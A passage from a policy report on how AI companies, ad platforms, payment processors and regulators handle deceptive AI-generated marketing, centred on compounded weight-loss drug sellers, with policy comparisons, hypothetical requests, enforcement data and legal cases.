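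| Runway | Bans use to "defraud, scam, or deliberately mislead" | Not named | Not named | Banned | Not named |

None of the six has a rule specifically about advertising, and none requires a seller to have evidence for a claim before publishing it, which is the central requirement in the FTC's approach to health products. A seller who asks for an advertisement promising a 53-pound weight loss doesn't have to tell the AI company where the number came from.

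Several of the rules also depend on the user's intent. Runway bans "deliberately" misleading people, and most of Google's rules on misleading content apply only to things done "in order to deceive". The FTC's test doesn't depend on intent, so a careless founder could break the law without clearly breaking the rules of the AI tool they used to make the advertisement.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on commercial deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes how the company gathered scattered rules into a new section on deceptive campaigns, which covers both political and commercial activity. An early version of Anthropic's policy already banned "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews". OpenAI's general policy doesn't mention fake reviews, but its guidance for an assistant that can carry out tasks online, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, bans fake reviews,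 testimonials and storefronts.

### Five requests

Suppose the telehealth company from the earlier examples sends five requests to these tools.

| Request | Result under the policies |
|---|---|
| An invented doctor, with a small disclaimer | Forbidden by all six |
| A face-swapped before-and-after photograph | Forbidden by all six if presented as a real customer |
| A "same active ingredient" claim | Unclear |
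| Hundreds of versions of a misleading advertisement | Forbidden if the seller knows the claim is false; otherwise often unclear |
| A service bot told to discourage cancellations | Depends on the instructions |

The first is modelled on the advertisements for Medvi:

> *Make a video of Dr. Spencer Langford, MD, recommending our weight-loss programme. The bottom of our website will say he may be an actor or AI.*

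SpaceXSI and Anthropic have the clearest rules against this. SpaceXSI bans fabricated identities, credentials and endorsements, and Anthropic bans fake personas and misrepresented professional credentials. Google's ban on misleading claims of health expertise also applies. OpenAI's ban on impersonation applies less clearly, because there is no real Dr. Langford to impersonate, but its ban on deceit covers the video, as do the general bans at Midjourney and Runway.

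The disclaimer probably doesn't help the seller. Google allows impersonation with "explicit disclosure", and Anthropic makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Neither company defines how prominent a disclosure must be, but a line at the bottom of a different page is hardly explicit or clear. A label throughout the video stating that the speaker is an AI-generated actor and not a doctor would be a much better defence.

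The second request is for a photograph:

> *Put this new face on the man in these before-and-after pictures. Caption: "Michael, 48 pounds in five months."*

Midjourney has the closest rule, which bars users of its image editor from making pictures intended to deceive. OpenAI and Runway also have rules on using people's images without consent, but OpenAI's covers a person's "likeness", and a body with somebody else's face may no longer be a recognisable likeness of anyone. The bans on deception are therefore the safer rules to rely on. They apply because of the caption, since the request would look like ordinary photo editing without it.

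The third is the hardest to judge:

> *Write a headline saying our compounded semaglutide has the same active ingredient as Wegovy.*

If the FDA is right that this phrase misleads customers, the headline breaks Anthropic's ban on misleading health information, which applies regardless of intent. But the FDA made this objection in warning letters, and a chatbot can't check what the pharmacy puts in the vial.

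SpaceXSI requires companies in regulated industries to follow their regulations, and Anthropic and Google ban uses that break the law. Those rules don't settle the matter either, because the FDA and the sellers disagree about the law. A sensible chatbot might write the headline with an equally prominent note that the FDA hasn't approved the product, which would tell customers more than a refusal would.

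The fourth request is for volume:

> *Our best ad says "Our patients lose 53 pounds on average." Write 300 versions for testing.*

None of the policies limits how many advertisements a customer may make. All 300 versions are forbidden if the seller invented the average, but they may be fine if good records support it. The bans on spam don't obviously apply to paid advertisements, though they would apply to emails like those described in the *James* lawsuit against Medvi. Running each version under a different invented doctor's name would also break Anthropic's rule against using networks of fake accounts to hide a common source.

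The policies are harder to apply when testing software picks a false version of an ad because it gets more clicks, and no one at the company has read it. That doesn't look like deliberately misleading anyone, so Runway's rule may not apply, but Anthropic's rule on health information would.

Requiring a person to read each version would help here. Anthropic had a similar rule until November. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company treated automatically generated content published to outsiders as a high-risk use that needed human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. The new policy drops that category, which seems to have been aimed mainly at news and media and so may never have covered advertisements.

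The last request is a standing instruction to a customer service bot. It could be harmless:

> *If customers want to cancel, offer them one month at half price. If they say no, cancel the subscription.*

Or it could be this:

> *Never mention the cancellation page. Keep asking questions until they give up. Tell them they'll lose their medical records.*

The policies allow the first version. The second breaks OpenAI's ban on manipulating or deceiving people and Anthropic's ban on manipulative techniques that impair decisions. It probably also breaks the federal subscription law, and therefore the policies that require users to obey the law. An instruction such as "try hard to keep them" falls between the two, and whether it breaks the policies would depend on what the bot did. Anthropic also requires bots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI.

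An AI company probably has the best evidence about the last of the five requests, because the seller has put its purpose in writing and the bot follows the same instruction in thousands of conversations.

### Why the rules are hard to enforce

In most cases an AI company knows much less. The same request for a testimonial from a man who lost 48 pounds could come from a seller with no such customer, a seller with a real customer who dislikes writing, a designer who needs sample text, or a novelist. Whether the testimonial is deceptive depends on facts about the business, but the AI model usually receives only the request.

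Most requests for marketing copy are presumably lawful, which makes even a good detector unreliable. In a made-up example, an AI company receives a million marketing requests, of which 1% are deceptive. Its detector catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 9,000 deceptive requests and 49,500 honest ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10,000 | 9,000 |
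| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **58,500** |

Only about 15% of the flagged requests are deceptive, so blocking them all would turn away more than five honest requests for each deceptive one. If the company could cut its false alarm rate to 0.5%, about 65% of the flagged requests would be deceptive. That might justify asking the user a question or showing a warning, but not closing accounts automatically.

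A seller can also split the work of creating a fake doctor among several companies' tools, using one company's chatbot to write the script, another's tool to make the face, and a third's to add a voice. The face by itself looks like any other portrait, and the script could be for a real doctor. The company whose tool combines the pieces has the best chance of noticing the deception, but that tool may be ordinary video-editing software with no AI in it.

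People also use AI companies' models through other firms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found it unclear how far distributors' contracts changed the original developers' rules. OpenAI now requires approval for services that give outsiders direct access to its models, but not for every app with a model built in. A white-label provider could therefore add an ad-writing tool to its package without OpenAI reviewing each storefront that uses it.

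OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications for review, according to the change log at the end of its usage policy. It dropped the registration requirement in November 2022 and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods instead. Pre-approval might have caught a tool built to write fake reviews, but it would be a slow way to supervise all the businesses that now use AI. It also wouldn't cover a founder who types requests into an ordinary chatbot, because there is no application to review.

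Most of this supervision doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer's licence may ban fraud, but when a seller runs the model on its own computers, no provider can see the requests or close the account. Writing a convincing review or advertisement doesn't require the best available model, so a determined seller loses little by using a free one.

Midjourney warns users that an input may break its rules even if the system accepts it, and describes itself as a small team. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their access after repeated ones. This is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it may not stop a seller who generates one fake photograph and uses it for months.

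### Do the models refuse?

A model can enforce a usage policy by refusing to write a deceptive advertisement. It is hard to find a published test from 2025 or 2026 of how often the main models refuse to write deceptive marketing for a lawful product, so how much protection this gives is unknown.

Some indirect evidence is discouraging. ChatGPT wrote all the fake reviews that Meng and colleagues needed for their experiment. They weren't counting refusals, so this shows only that a model would write fake reviews, not how often it would do so for a seller who admitted they were fake.

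Gressel and colleagues, who studied romance-baiting scams, tested safety filters, which are programs that scan text for harmful content. The filters caught none of the scam conversations. Friendly messages sent over several weeks contain little that looks harmful in itself, as does a cheerful testimonial. But the filters were designed to detect harmful text in general and had no information about the sender. A system built to find fake testimonials, with access to a customer's history, might do better.

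A useful test would send each of the five requests in three versions. In the first, the seller would say that the customer is real or that records support the figure. In the second, the seller would admit to inventing the customer or the figure, and in the third, the seller would give no explanation. A good model should help in the first case, refuse in the second and perhaps ask a question in the third. Testing only the dishonest versions would give a high score to a model that refuses all weight-loss advertising, even though that model would be useless to honest sellers.

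### Whom the companies report banning

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or almost 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions as well as its usage policy, so it doesn't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to deceptive sellers.

The companies' published case studies are more informative. These are the fraud cases that the companies or the press have singled out in recent reports:

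| Report | Fraud case | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) | Networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Criminal scam |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men | Criminal scam |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | People posing as law firms to target fraud victims | Criminal scam |
| Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) | A network of fake dating apps | Criminal scam |

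All four are criminal scams, and none involves a registered business misleading customers about a lawful product. These are prominent examples, so other cases in the reports could be different. Anthropic also describes its cases as the most "notable and novel" it has found. Exaggerated diet advertisements are neither notable nor novel, so a company could have banned thousands of people for writing them without mentioning it.

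AI companies give state and political campaigns a good deal of attention too. OpenAI's February 2026 report also covered influence campaigns and a state-linked harassment effort, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. Anthropic's September 2026 report has 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, according to its contents page.

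The businesses in Anthropic's account were involved in other kinds of misuse. Its report covers companies that sell spyware, and its October announcement mentions commercial firms running networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Those firms used much the same technique as the affiliates who sold LeanSpa's diet pills through fake news sites. Anthropic is evidently willing to act against commercial customers, at least when the deception involves a large hidden network.

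The Indonesian dating scam also involved ordinary marketing work. Sophia (2026), in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, reports that its operators used ChatGPT to write promotional text and advertisements. Writing copy for a dating service is a normal request, but it became part of a crime because the service was fake and the operators pressed their targets to make large payments. OpenAI believed the scam defrauded hundreds of people a month, so it evidently found enough information to understand the whole operation. OpenAI might be able to do the same for a deceptive telehealth company if it looked.

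The companies' separate frameworks for severe risks are unlikely to fill the gap. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks focused on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation that year, but only on a severe scale. None listed ordinary consumer fraud, which is reasonable for documents about catastrophes, but it leaves the problem to the same teams that handle spam, harassment and dating scams.

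### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

The FTC has tried to hold an AI company responsible for what its customers might do. From April 2021, Rytr's AI writing assistant included a feature for generating testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of breaking the law by offering that feature.

According to the complaint, a subscriber could enter a few generic words and get a detailed review with specific facts the subscriber never supplied. Anyone who posted it as their own experience would almost certainly be making false claims. Some subscribers allegedly produced hundreds of reviews, and a few produced tens of thousands.

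The FTC argued that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive people, which can make a supplier liable alongside the person who tells the lie. It also argued that the service was unfair in itself, because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews that hurt customers and honest competitors. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose.

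The FTC's commissioners voted 3-2 for the case against Rytr, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting against it. They voted 5-0 for the other new cases announced that day, which were against companies accused of making false claims about their own products. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the Rytr order aside, about a year after it had become final. The agency concluded that the complaint hadn't shown a violation of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

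A review generator has honest uses. A real customer could use one to turn a few notes into a paragraph, then correct any invented details. The FTC called the reviews "potentially" false and, when it announced the case, didn't cite one that had misled a buyer. But few honest customers need ten thousand reviews. A narrower order that limited the number of reviews per subscriber, or stopped the tool from adding facts, might have prevented most of the harm and still allowed honest uses.

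The order applied to services dedicated to reviews or promoted for writing them. ChatGPT and Claude are general tools, so the order wouldn't have covered most of the companies in the table of policies even if it had stayed in force. Fake reviews are still illegal without it. Sellers who use them are subject to the FTC's reviews rule, and a state could still try to sue a toolmaker under state law.

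A general AI company is in a very different position from LeadClick, a supplier that courts held liable. LeadClick's staff knowingly approved the fake news sites, and one employee advised an affiliate to keep his fake reporter's picture. A chatbot could give the same advice today without anyone at the AI company knowing. If liability depends on what people at the company know, the advice carries less legal risk for the company when a chatbot gives it.

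### Should AI companies police their customers' advertising?

The best argument for making AI companies police deceptive marketing is that they may have a false testimonial on their servers before the advertisement runs, while the FTC usually hears about it after customers have paid. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) says that AI developers have a "unique vantage point" on misuse, different from that of email providers or social networks. The report is about threats such as scams and surveillance, but the point also applies to a seller who asks one chatbot for 300 versions of an advertisement. The AI company may have all of those versions in one account, whereas an investigator would have to collect them from many places.

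Some of the cases also require little judgement. An AI company can decide that an invented doctor shouldn't recommend a medicine without settling a dispute about drug law. It could start by having its model prompt users to say whether a testimonial comes from a real customer. Answering would take an honest seller a few seconds, but a dishonest one would have to lie in writing, and an agency that later obtained the conversation could use the lie as evidence of what the founder knew.

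One objection is that AI companies would become private judges of what businesses may say. If OpenAI or Anthropic treated every FDA letter as proof, a seller could lose access to its software over an accusation that no court had examined. Small companies would suffer most, because a company with two employees and AI customer service might be unable to operate the next day. Anthropic's old policy allowed it to restrict customers when it learned of a violation, while its new policy allows it to do so when it suspects one. OpenAI, Google and Runway offer appeals, but these help only if the company answers them quickly.

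Privacy is another concern, because an AI company might have to read a customer's other conversations or ask for business records to find out whether a testimonial is true. Many honest companies would reasonably object to that, and telehealth companies might expose patients' information.

Legal liability could also have perverse effects. If AI companies were liable only for deception they knew about, monitoring their customers more closely would increase their risk, so they might avoid it. If they were liable whether they knew or not, they would probably refuse a lot of lawful marketing. Holding them responsible for tools designed or promoted for deception, as the FTC tried to do with Rytr, avoids the worst of both problems but would do little about general chatbots.

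The more practical approach is for AI companies to use evidence that other people have already found. After Futurism published the originals of Medvi's altered photographs in May 2025, OpenAI, Midjourney and Runway didn't need to detect the alterations from individual requests. An AI company could check its customer list against news investigations and published warning letters, then ask any business named in them for an explanation and look more closely at its account. Anthropic's new policy provides for warnings and limits as well as bans, so the first response wouldn't have to be a ban. It is unclear whether any of the companies checked Medvi in this way.

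Losing one account might not hurt a seller much while other companies offer similar tools. Bans would be more effective if AI companies shared the names of the businesses they ban, and Anthropic already shares intelligence with industry partners about some of the operations it disrupts. But a shared list would make mistakes much more harmful, because an honest seller banned by one company could lose access to the others' tools too.

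## Can advertising platforms and suppliers stop what regulators miss?

A two-person company that can rewrite its whole website in an afternoon still needs an advertising platform to reach many customers, a payment processor to charge their cards, and, if it sells prescription drugs, clinicians and a pharmacy. Each of these suppliers serves many sellers, so it can stop a lot of them with one decision, without a court's permission.

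| Supplier | What the seller needs it for | What it can see | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | New customers | The advertisements and who paid for them | Whether the claims are true |
| Affiliate network | Outside marketers | Which affiliates bring in customers | Pages and emails that affiliates hide |
| Payment processor | Card payments | Chargebacks, refunds and the owner's identity | The advertisements |
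| White-label provider | Clinicians and shipping | Prescriptions across many brands | Affiliates' advertisements |
| Pharmacy | The drug | Ingredients, labels and volumes | What customers were promised |

These suppliers also earn money from the sellers they would be cutting off. The best evidence of how that affects their decisions comes from Reuters, which has seen some internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

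### Meta's record on scam advertising

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to Reuters articles from November and December 2025 reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents behind these figures gave a selective view. He called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said Meta had later found a lower figure, which he declined to give.

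Even an accurate figure wouldn't measure legal-adjacent fraud, because the estimate included illegal gambling and may have left out misleading advertisements that broke none of Meta's rules. There could be many of these. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% violated the company's policies. The others included offers of 80% off a designer brand.

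Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising, but Meta charged them more in its auctions. Stone said that in tests these "penalty bids" reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue.

A higher price won't necessarily stop a profitable seller. The two-person company in the earlier break-even example paid $400 to win a customer who brought in a margin of $600. If the penalty raised that cost to $500, the company would need 3,000 customers a year instead of 1,500 to break even, but it would still make money on each one.

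Reuters also described several other decisions, some of which Meta disputes:

| According to the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| In early 2025, the team vetting advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit |
| A special team cut banned advertising from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in half a year; Meta disbanded it, and the share rose to about 16% | The team was always temporary |
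| Staff copied regulators' likely searches of the public Ad Library and deleted the scams they found | This removed the advertisements from Meta's platforms too |
| Meta chose not to verify all advertisers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion | Verification is "not a silver bullet", and 70% of revenue already comes from verified advertisers |

The Chinese figures suggest that Meta can reduce bad advertising quickly when it assigns people to it. The Ad Library searches make Meta's progress harder to check from outside, because a regulator who tries a few obvious search terms may be looking at the part of the library that Meta has cleaned most thoroughly.

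Verification means checking who an advertiser is before running its advertisements. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which require verification, scam advertisements immediately fell by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, including 96% for investment scams, but the government also fined Meta and scanned advertisements with its own AI system.

A registered company like Medvi could pass an identity check and still make false claims. Identity checks would be more useful for tracing affiliates. If the page of "Dr. Spencer Langford MD" had shown which business paid for its advertisements, investigators could have seen immediately whether it was Medvi or someone else.

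Meta's tools can also make an advertisement more deceptive than the one the advertiser submitted. In November 2025 the reporter Jeff Horwitz bought test advertisements asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. A Meta feature called Advantage+ suggested ten AI-made variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", though there was no system. Meta suggested approving all the variants so that it could spend the budget on the ones that did best. Horwitz declined, but a busy founder might approve them without reading them.

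### The letter from 35 attorneys general

In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to Meta about weight-loss advertising. They alleged that Meta was letting companies use deceptive AI-generated before-and-after photographs and false guarantees, according to *AG Sunday Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Crack Down* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2025). The Arizona Attorney General's Office adds that some advertisements used AI-generated nurses, pharmacists and police officers.

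The attorneys general asked Meta to enforce its existing policies and to go further by accepting advertisements only for FDA-approved prescription drugs, banning AI-generated content from weight-loss drug advertisements, and requiring sellers to disclose risks and side effects. They also asked for clearer labels on AI content and better tools to find unlabelled material.

The first of these requests would have the largest effect, because it would remove every advertisement for a compounded GLP-1 drug from Meta's platforms, including an honest one that gave the full price and stated that the FDA hadn't approved the product. Banning AI-generated content is easier to justify where it shows a patient or a doctor, but a blanket ban would also prohibit a harmless AI-drawn background. Neither rule would stop a seller from advertising an approved drug with a false price or a real actor posing as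 a patient.

Enforcing the old rules might have helped a good deal. The Capitol Forum's *Oral Tirzepatide Ads Could Conflict with Meta's Ad Policy* (2026) suggested that ads for the tablets in the OpenLoop lawsuit may already have broken those rules.

It is unclear what Meta changed in response to the letter, but in April 2026 Buntz searched the Ad Library and still easily found invented doctors promoting Medvi. The letter was only a request, so Meta could ignore it unless the states sued. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands did sue Meta in December 2025, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud and profiting from scams. Meta strongly disputes the allegations.

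### Who is responsible for an advertisement?

Meta has a legal defence that a seller doesn't. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, a website generally isn't liable as the publisher of what other people post on it, which can include paid advertisements. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 blocked a negligence claim over scam advertisements on Facebook. But it let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Meta had broken its promise to users to act against such advertisements.

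Section 230 covers only content that somebody else provides. The Second Circuit denied the defence to LeadClick, the affiliate network, because its staff had helped develop the fake news sites. A platform whose AI feature adds a false claim to an advertisement might lose protection for a similar reason, but the law on this is unsettled.

Some members of Congress want to narrow the protection. The SCAM Act, introduced in February 2026, would require platforms to take "reasonable steps" against deceptive paid advertisements, including verifying advertisers' identities, according to CongressDocket's summary. The House text, from Rep. Dan Meuser's office (2026), accuses some platforms of abandoning tighter checks to protect their profits.

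A seller can't use Section 230 to avoid responsibility for marketing it pays affiliates to do. The FTC expects sellers to tell affiliates what they may claim, check what they publish and stop paying those who break the rules. In 2011 Legacy Learning Systems, which sold guitar lessons on DVD, agreed to pay $250,000 after the FTC alleged that its affiliates had posed as ordinary customers and independent reviewers. The settlement required it to monitor its 50 highest-earning affiliates every month, along with a random sample of 50 others.

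Checking a hundred affiliates a month would be a lot of work for two people, but a chatbot could do most of it and flag pages for a founder to review. A company that uses AI to produce thousands of advertisements therefore has little basis for claiming that it can't check its affiliates' pages.

The FTC has also begun to look at the platforms' part in deception. On September 24, 2026, it asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses (FTC, 2026). It is concerned about platforms' ad-optimisation tools, from which platforms profit "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", according to the notice quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). Comments were due by November 30, according to PolicyRisk's *Digital Firm Settles FTC Unfair Practices Claims*, so a binding rule is probably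 a long way off.

A new rule against impersonating businesses and governments might not reach much of the marketing described in the Medvi case. It would apply to LeanSpa's fake news sites, because an advertisement that falsely claims to come from CNN impersonates a business. But an invented "Dr. Langford" is neither a business nor a government, and a false average weight loss figure involves no impersonation.

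An earlier proposal, in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would have done more by covering the impersonation of individuals, including fictitious ones, and the suppliers who help impersonators. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* explains that the proposal could have applied to a payment processor that knowingly served a scammer. The law firm also warned that nobody could predict when the FTC would decide that a supplier had "reason to know" about a scam.

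The current FTC may be reluctant to stretch the law that far. In 2026, Christopher Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, said it was concentrating on statutes Congress had told it to enforce, such as the subscription law, rather than on "novel applications of the law".

### One provider, many storefronts

The lawsuit against OpenLoop, the white-label provider that supplied Medvi, describes many brands depending on one company. The complaint, *Day v. OpenLoop Health Inc* (2025), calls Medvi one of "dozens" of nearly identical websites selling the same tirzepatide tablets. It names about a dozen, including Agile Telehealth, Diddly Health and FuturHealth. Each allegedly had its own OpenLoop "waiting room", a web page where patients wait for an online appointment. Diddly Health's terms of use allegedly matched OpenLoop's in everything important except the names.

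According to the complaint, the number of brands was itself misleading, because customers who saw many companies selling the tablets would assume doctors widely accepted them. The plaintiff also alleges that OpenLoop controls Triad Rx, the pharmacy that made the tablets, citing state filings that list OpenLoop's chief executive as an officer or agent of a related pharmacy company. No court has ruled on these allegations. The list of brands may not be exact, since the plaintiff's lawyers removed one in January 2026.

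OpenLoop and Triad Rx argue that compounding is legal and that no law requires FDA approval for a compounded tablet, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*. They say the plaintiff is trying to turn dissatisfaction with a treatment into a racketeering case. He took the tablets for little more than a week, so his experience is weak evidence that they don't work. His lawyers rely mainly on the chemistry. Eli Lilly, which makes the approved injections and has a commercial interest in discouraging copies, says nobody has tested any tirzepatide tablet in humans.

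If the tablets don't work, acting against the provider would be far more efficient than pursuing each brand. OpenLoop could end its clinicians' prescribing of the tablets across all its storefronts on the same day. Its chief executive's LinkedIn profile says it supports more than 170 organisations, about three times the 55 telehealth companies that got FDA warning letters in February and June 2026. Many of those organisations may sell nothing questionable, so 170 is only a rough guide to a provider's reach.

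A provider can also correct any misleading phrase that it supplies to its clients. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that some of the companies in the June letters claimed to use an "FDA-approved pharmacy". If a phrase like that came from a provider's template, the provider could fix it at the source, though each storefront would still have to update its own pages.

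Regulators also have more power over a provider's licensed clinicians and pharmacies than over a marketing company. A practical rule would require providers to approve each storefront's health claims, name the actual pharmacy on every label and keep records of complaints by brand. A provider that saw the same complaint about six brands could investigate the product they shared.

This would do less about affiliates' advertising, which a provider may never see. Sellers could also change providers. Medvi already used two, so losing OpenLoop might not have stopped it for long. A second lawsuit from the same law firm, *Freeland v. Foothills Pharmacy* (2026), makes similar allegations about tirzepatide tablets from a different pharmacy. If both complaints are right, a seller that lost one supplier of the tablets could have found another.

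The FDA could go further up the supply chain. Early in 2026 it said it would restrict the active ingredients used in mass-marketed compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare. A pharmacy without these ingredients can't make the drugs for any brand, whatever its name. But it can't make them for a patient who needs a special formula either, unless the restriction includes an exception.

### Following the payments

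The best evidence that one type of supplier can disrupt many sellers comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied websites that used spam to sell medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They bought products from the sites to find out which banks handled the sellers' card payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Sellers could replace a web address cheaply, but getting a new merchant account took more time and money.

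In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed sellers of counterfeit medicines and software for two years while brand owners complained about them to the card networks. Banks closed accounts, and sellers looked for new ones. Persistent complaints seriously disrupted some businesses, but the more determined sellers adapted by changing banks or screening out customers who looked like investigators.

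The comparison with telehealth companies isn't exact. Spam pharmacies often sold prescription drugs without a prescription, so a test purchase could show a bank that the business was illegal. A test purchase from a deceptive telehealth company might produce a real prescription and a drug from a licensed pharmacy, but it wouldn't show whether the doctor in the advertisement existed. Telehealth companies may also use many more banks than the spammers did.

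A payment processor is more likely to notice hidden fees and difficult cancellations, because they lead to chargebacks. But it may see no sign of an invented endorsement, and a seller can disguise its chargeback rate, as Zealthy's executives allegedly did.

Payment companies can also recognise a founder who returns with a new company. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH, which banks use to report merchants whose accounts they have closed for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. Entries include the main owners' names and stay on the list for five years. A founder can register a new company in a day, but the next bank may still find the old one on the list.

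### What would stricter blocking cost?

Stricter blocking would also hit honest sellers. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how certain the platform is and how much each kind of mistake costs. If its estimates are accurate, a ban does more good than harm when:

**chance that the seller is deceptive × harm the ban prevents > chance that the seller is honest × harm the ban causes**

A 95% threshold minimizes expected harm only if banning an honest seller does 19 times as much harm as leaving a deceptive one alone. For an 80% threshold, the ratio is four to one. Suppose Meta finds 1,000 advertisers that each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Under its 95% rule, it would ban none of them, and about 900 frauds would continue. If it banned them all, about 100 honest businesses would lose their advertising, which could ruin a small company that gets most of its customers from Facebook.

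Platforms can avoid some of these mistakes by pausing an advertisement and asking for proof. An advertiser that shows a named doctor could supply a licence number, which anyone can check against state records. A seller that invented the doctor would have no valid number to send. The check might delay an honest seller by a day or two. Proof of a claim about average weight loss is harder to judge, and Meta's reviewers are poorly placed to decide whether a study is good enough.

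According to a summary of the SCAM Act on congress.wiki, platforms that are made legally liable might remove lawful advertisements to avoid lawsuits, and the cost of compliance could burden small businesses most. Meta could afford the $2 billion it estimated for verification, about 1.2% of its 2024 revenue, but a small platform would have much less to spend.

A supplier's decision can also be hard to challenge. A company that the FTC sues can defend itself before a judge, but a company that loses its merchant account may get only a short email. A wrong entry on MATCH could then make it hard for the founder to open another account. Government pressure can make this worse. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that served payday lenders and other businesses with a high risk of fraud. Critics said banks had dropped lawful customers to avoid trouble,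 and the department ended the programme in 2017. Regulators that want suppliers to drop a seller should give public reasons, and the seller should have a quick way to appeal.

Sellers who lose one supplier can also go elsewhere. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers, Reuters found, Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries. An internal Meta document from March 2025 acknowledged that the harm moved with them. Taiwan's rule therefore protected people in Taiwan partly by shifting harm to users elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of its lost revenue. A worldwide rule would prevent this shift on Meta's platforms, but a banned advertiser could still go to a competitor.

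## Would AI tools, new laws or other enforcers let regulators keep up?

A platform or payment processor can cut off a seller, but it can't order refunds or stop the founders from starting again elsewhere. That takes legal powers, and the FTC is unlikely to get many more staff soon. AI tools might let the agencies do more with the staff they have. New laws might make cases easier to win, and state officials, customers or competitors might bring cases that federal agencies don't.

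### AI at the FDA

In September 2025 the FDA said it was already using AI "to proactively surveil and review drug ads". AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* points out that the statement gave no other information about these tools.

At a 2026 conference of food and drug lawyers, FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with letters about drug promotion, although the agency had said publicly that it didn't use AI for enforcement (Turow, 2026, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, and AI now does much of that.

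The FDA is sending more letters about drug advertising. By its own count, it sent drug companies one warning letter in 2023 and none in 2024. In 2025 it sent more than 200 enforcement letters about prescription drug promotion, 74 of them to manufacturers, according to King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review*. These counts aren't quite comparable, because 64 of the 74 were untitled letters, which are milder than warning letters.

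The increase came in a year when the FDA cut many staff from the office that reviews drug promotion. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads* asked whether AI was really supposed to replace them. AI may have helped, but a change of priorities could explain most of the increase, since staff can fill in form letters without it.

Steven Musser, an FDA official, told the conference that AI doesn't judge the quality of scientific evidence. It may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three didn't, without assessing which studies were done well. That makes it less useful for challenging a weight-loss claim when the dispute is about whether the seller's study is good enough. AI can also give different answers to the same question, which a seller's lawyers would point out.

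Advertisers can use the same technology. The advertising agency Real Chemistry built a system that monitors the FDA's letters so that drug companies can learn from them, according to Fierce Pharma's *Real Chemistry debuts AI tool*. Such a tool could help an honest company correct a misleading phrase, but a deceptive company could use it to find wording that the FDA hasn't objected to yet, and have a chatbot rewrite its advertisements the same day.

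### Sixty million advertisements in Britain

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulatory body funded by the advertising industry, has published much more about its results. Its monitoring system collects advertisements from social media, search results and websites, and AI models pick out those likely to break a particular rule. According to an ASA briefing note, staff get a weekly list of these advertisements with an explanation of the possible problems, and they decide what to do.

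| Year | Advertisements scanned | Advertisements changed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 3 million | 27,378 |
| 2024 | 28 million | 33,903 |
| 2025 | 59.6 million | 22,383 |

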